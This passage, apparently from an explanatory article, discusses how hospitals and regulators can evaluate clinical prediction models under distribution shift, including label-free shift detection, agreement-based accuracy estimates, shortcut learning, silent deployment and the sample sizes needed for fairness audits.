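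In the sepsis study, Wong and colleagues found that the model's performance in each group closely followed that group's rate of sepsis, with no major differences by age, sex, race or ethnicity beyond this. Performance could still differ considerably between groups with different sepsis rates, such as older and younger patients, so it is easy to read too much into the audit.

### Detecting failure when labels are missing

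A hospital using a model sees the model's inputs and predictions immediately, but may wait months for the outcomes or never learn them. Without outcomes, it can still test whether the inputs have changed. Yang and colleagues used a frozen pretrained network to turn each X-ray into a representation, and measured the distance between the representations from two sites. They compared this distance with those they got after shuffling the images between sites, which show how large a difference chance would produce.

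With thousands of images, a statistical test for changes in the inputs can detect differences too small to matter. It can also miss concept shift completely, because the inputs may not change. A detected difference doesn't show that the model has become less accurate, but it is a reason to collect labels and check.

A hospital can also estimate a model's accuracy from the model's own confidence. If the model is well calibrated, 1,000 predictions with an average confidence of 85% should include about 850 correct ones. But Suleman and colleagues point out that networks can be overconfident on unfamiliar data, so the estimate is least reliable on the data for which a hospital most needs it.

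*Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) describes a method by Baek and colleagues that compares models with one another. When source and target accuracy lie on a line, the rate at which two models agree tends to follow the same line, and measuring agreement takes no labels. Ignoring the rescaling for simplicity, suppose one pair of models agrees on 80% of source cases and 60% of target cases, and another pair agrees on 90% and 75%. The line through these points is

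target = 1.5 × source − 60,

so a model with a source accuracy of 88% should have a target accuracy of about 72%.

The method failed when the data contained a spurious correlation. The models then agreed with each other more often than they were right, so estimating accuracy from agreement would overestimate it. This is probably because models that learn the same shortcut make the same mistakes. If they have all learned to associate a metal marker with pneumonia, they will all diagnose pneumonia in healthy patients with markers.

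A hospital that records which group each patient belongs to can also track the model's predictions by group. Suppose alerts for women fall from 10% of patients to 6%, while alerts for men stay at 10%. Either fewer women are ill or the model is missing more of those who are. The hospital could find out which by checking a random sample of women that includes some without alerts, because any missed cases would be among them.

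Even when outcomes are known, the model may have affected them, as in the sepsis study. A hospital can avoid this by running a new model silently, with its scores hidden from staff, before putting it into use. Wong and colleagues wanted to run both versions silently but couldn't, because the hospitals already depended on the alerts.

### What hospitals and regulators can conclude

A held-out test on the developer's own data supports claims about patients like those in the data. It can help a hospital shortlist models by accuracy, but the X-ray results give little reason to use it for shortlisting by fairness. In 2024, Yang and colleagues noted that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relied on such assessments by developers and didn't require external validation of clinical models.

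An external test at one hospital can show that a model doesn't work everywhere, but a good result there doesn't guarantee a good result at the next hospital. Testing at several hospitals is more informative, mainly because it shows how much results vary. In the second sepsis study, AUCs ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and that range is more useful to a regulator than the average. Thresholds ranged from 14 to 37, which is a reason to require each hospital to set its own.

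Local fine-tuning complicates approval because the model in Atlanta then differs slightly from the one in Cleveland. Suleman and colleagues report that the FDA has recommended plans that specify in advance how a developer may change a model. A regulator could use such a plan to assess the tuning and the checks that follow it, as well as the original model. None of the tests described here shows whether the models improve patients' outcomes. Wong and colleagues measured how well the model predicted sepsis. Finding out whether its alerts reduced deaths would take a study comparing patients' outcomes with and without the alerts.

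A silent test on a hospital's own patients is the most direct evidence of how a model will perform there, and the hospital should repeat it when its scanners, patients or practices change. Measuring fairness this way takes a lot of data. If a model misses about 20% of cases, estimating the difference in miss rates between two groups to within 3.2 points, the size of the gap in the Boston example, takes about 1,200 sick patients from each group. For a disease that affects 4% of patients, that means testing about 30,000 people per group. Many hospitals would have to pool their results with other hospitals, which would give the average gap across all of them instead of each hospital's own.
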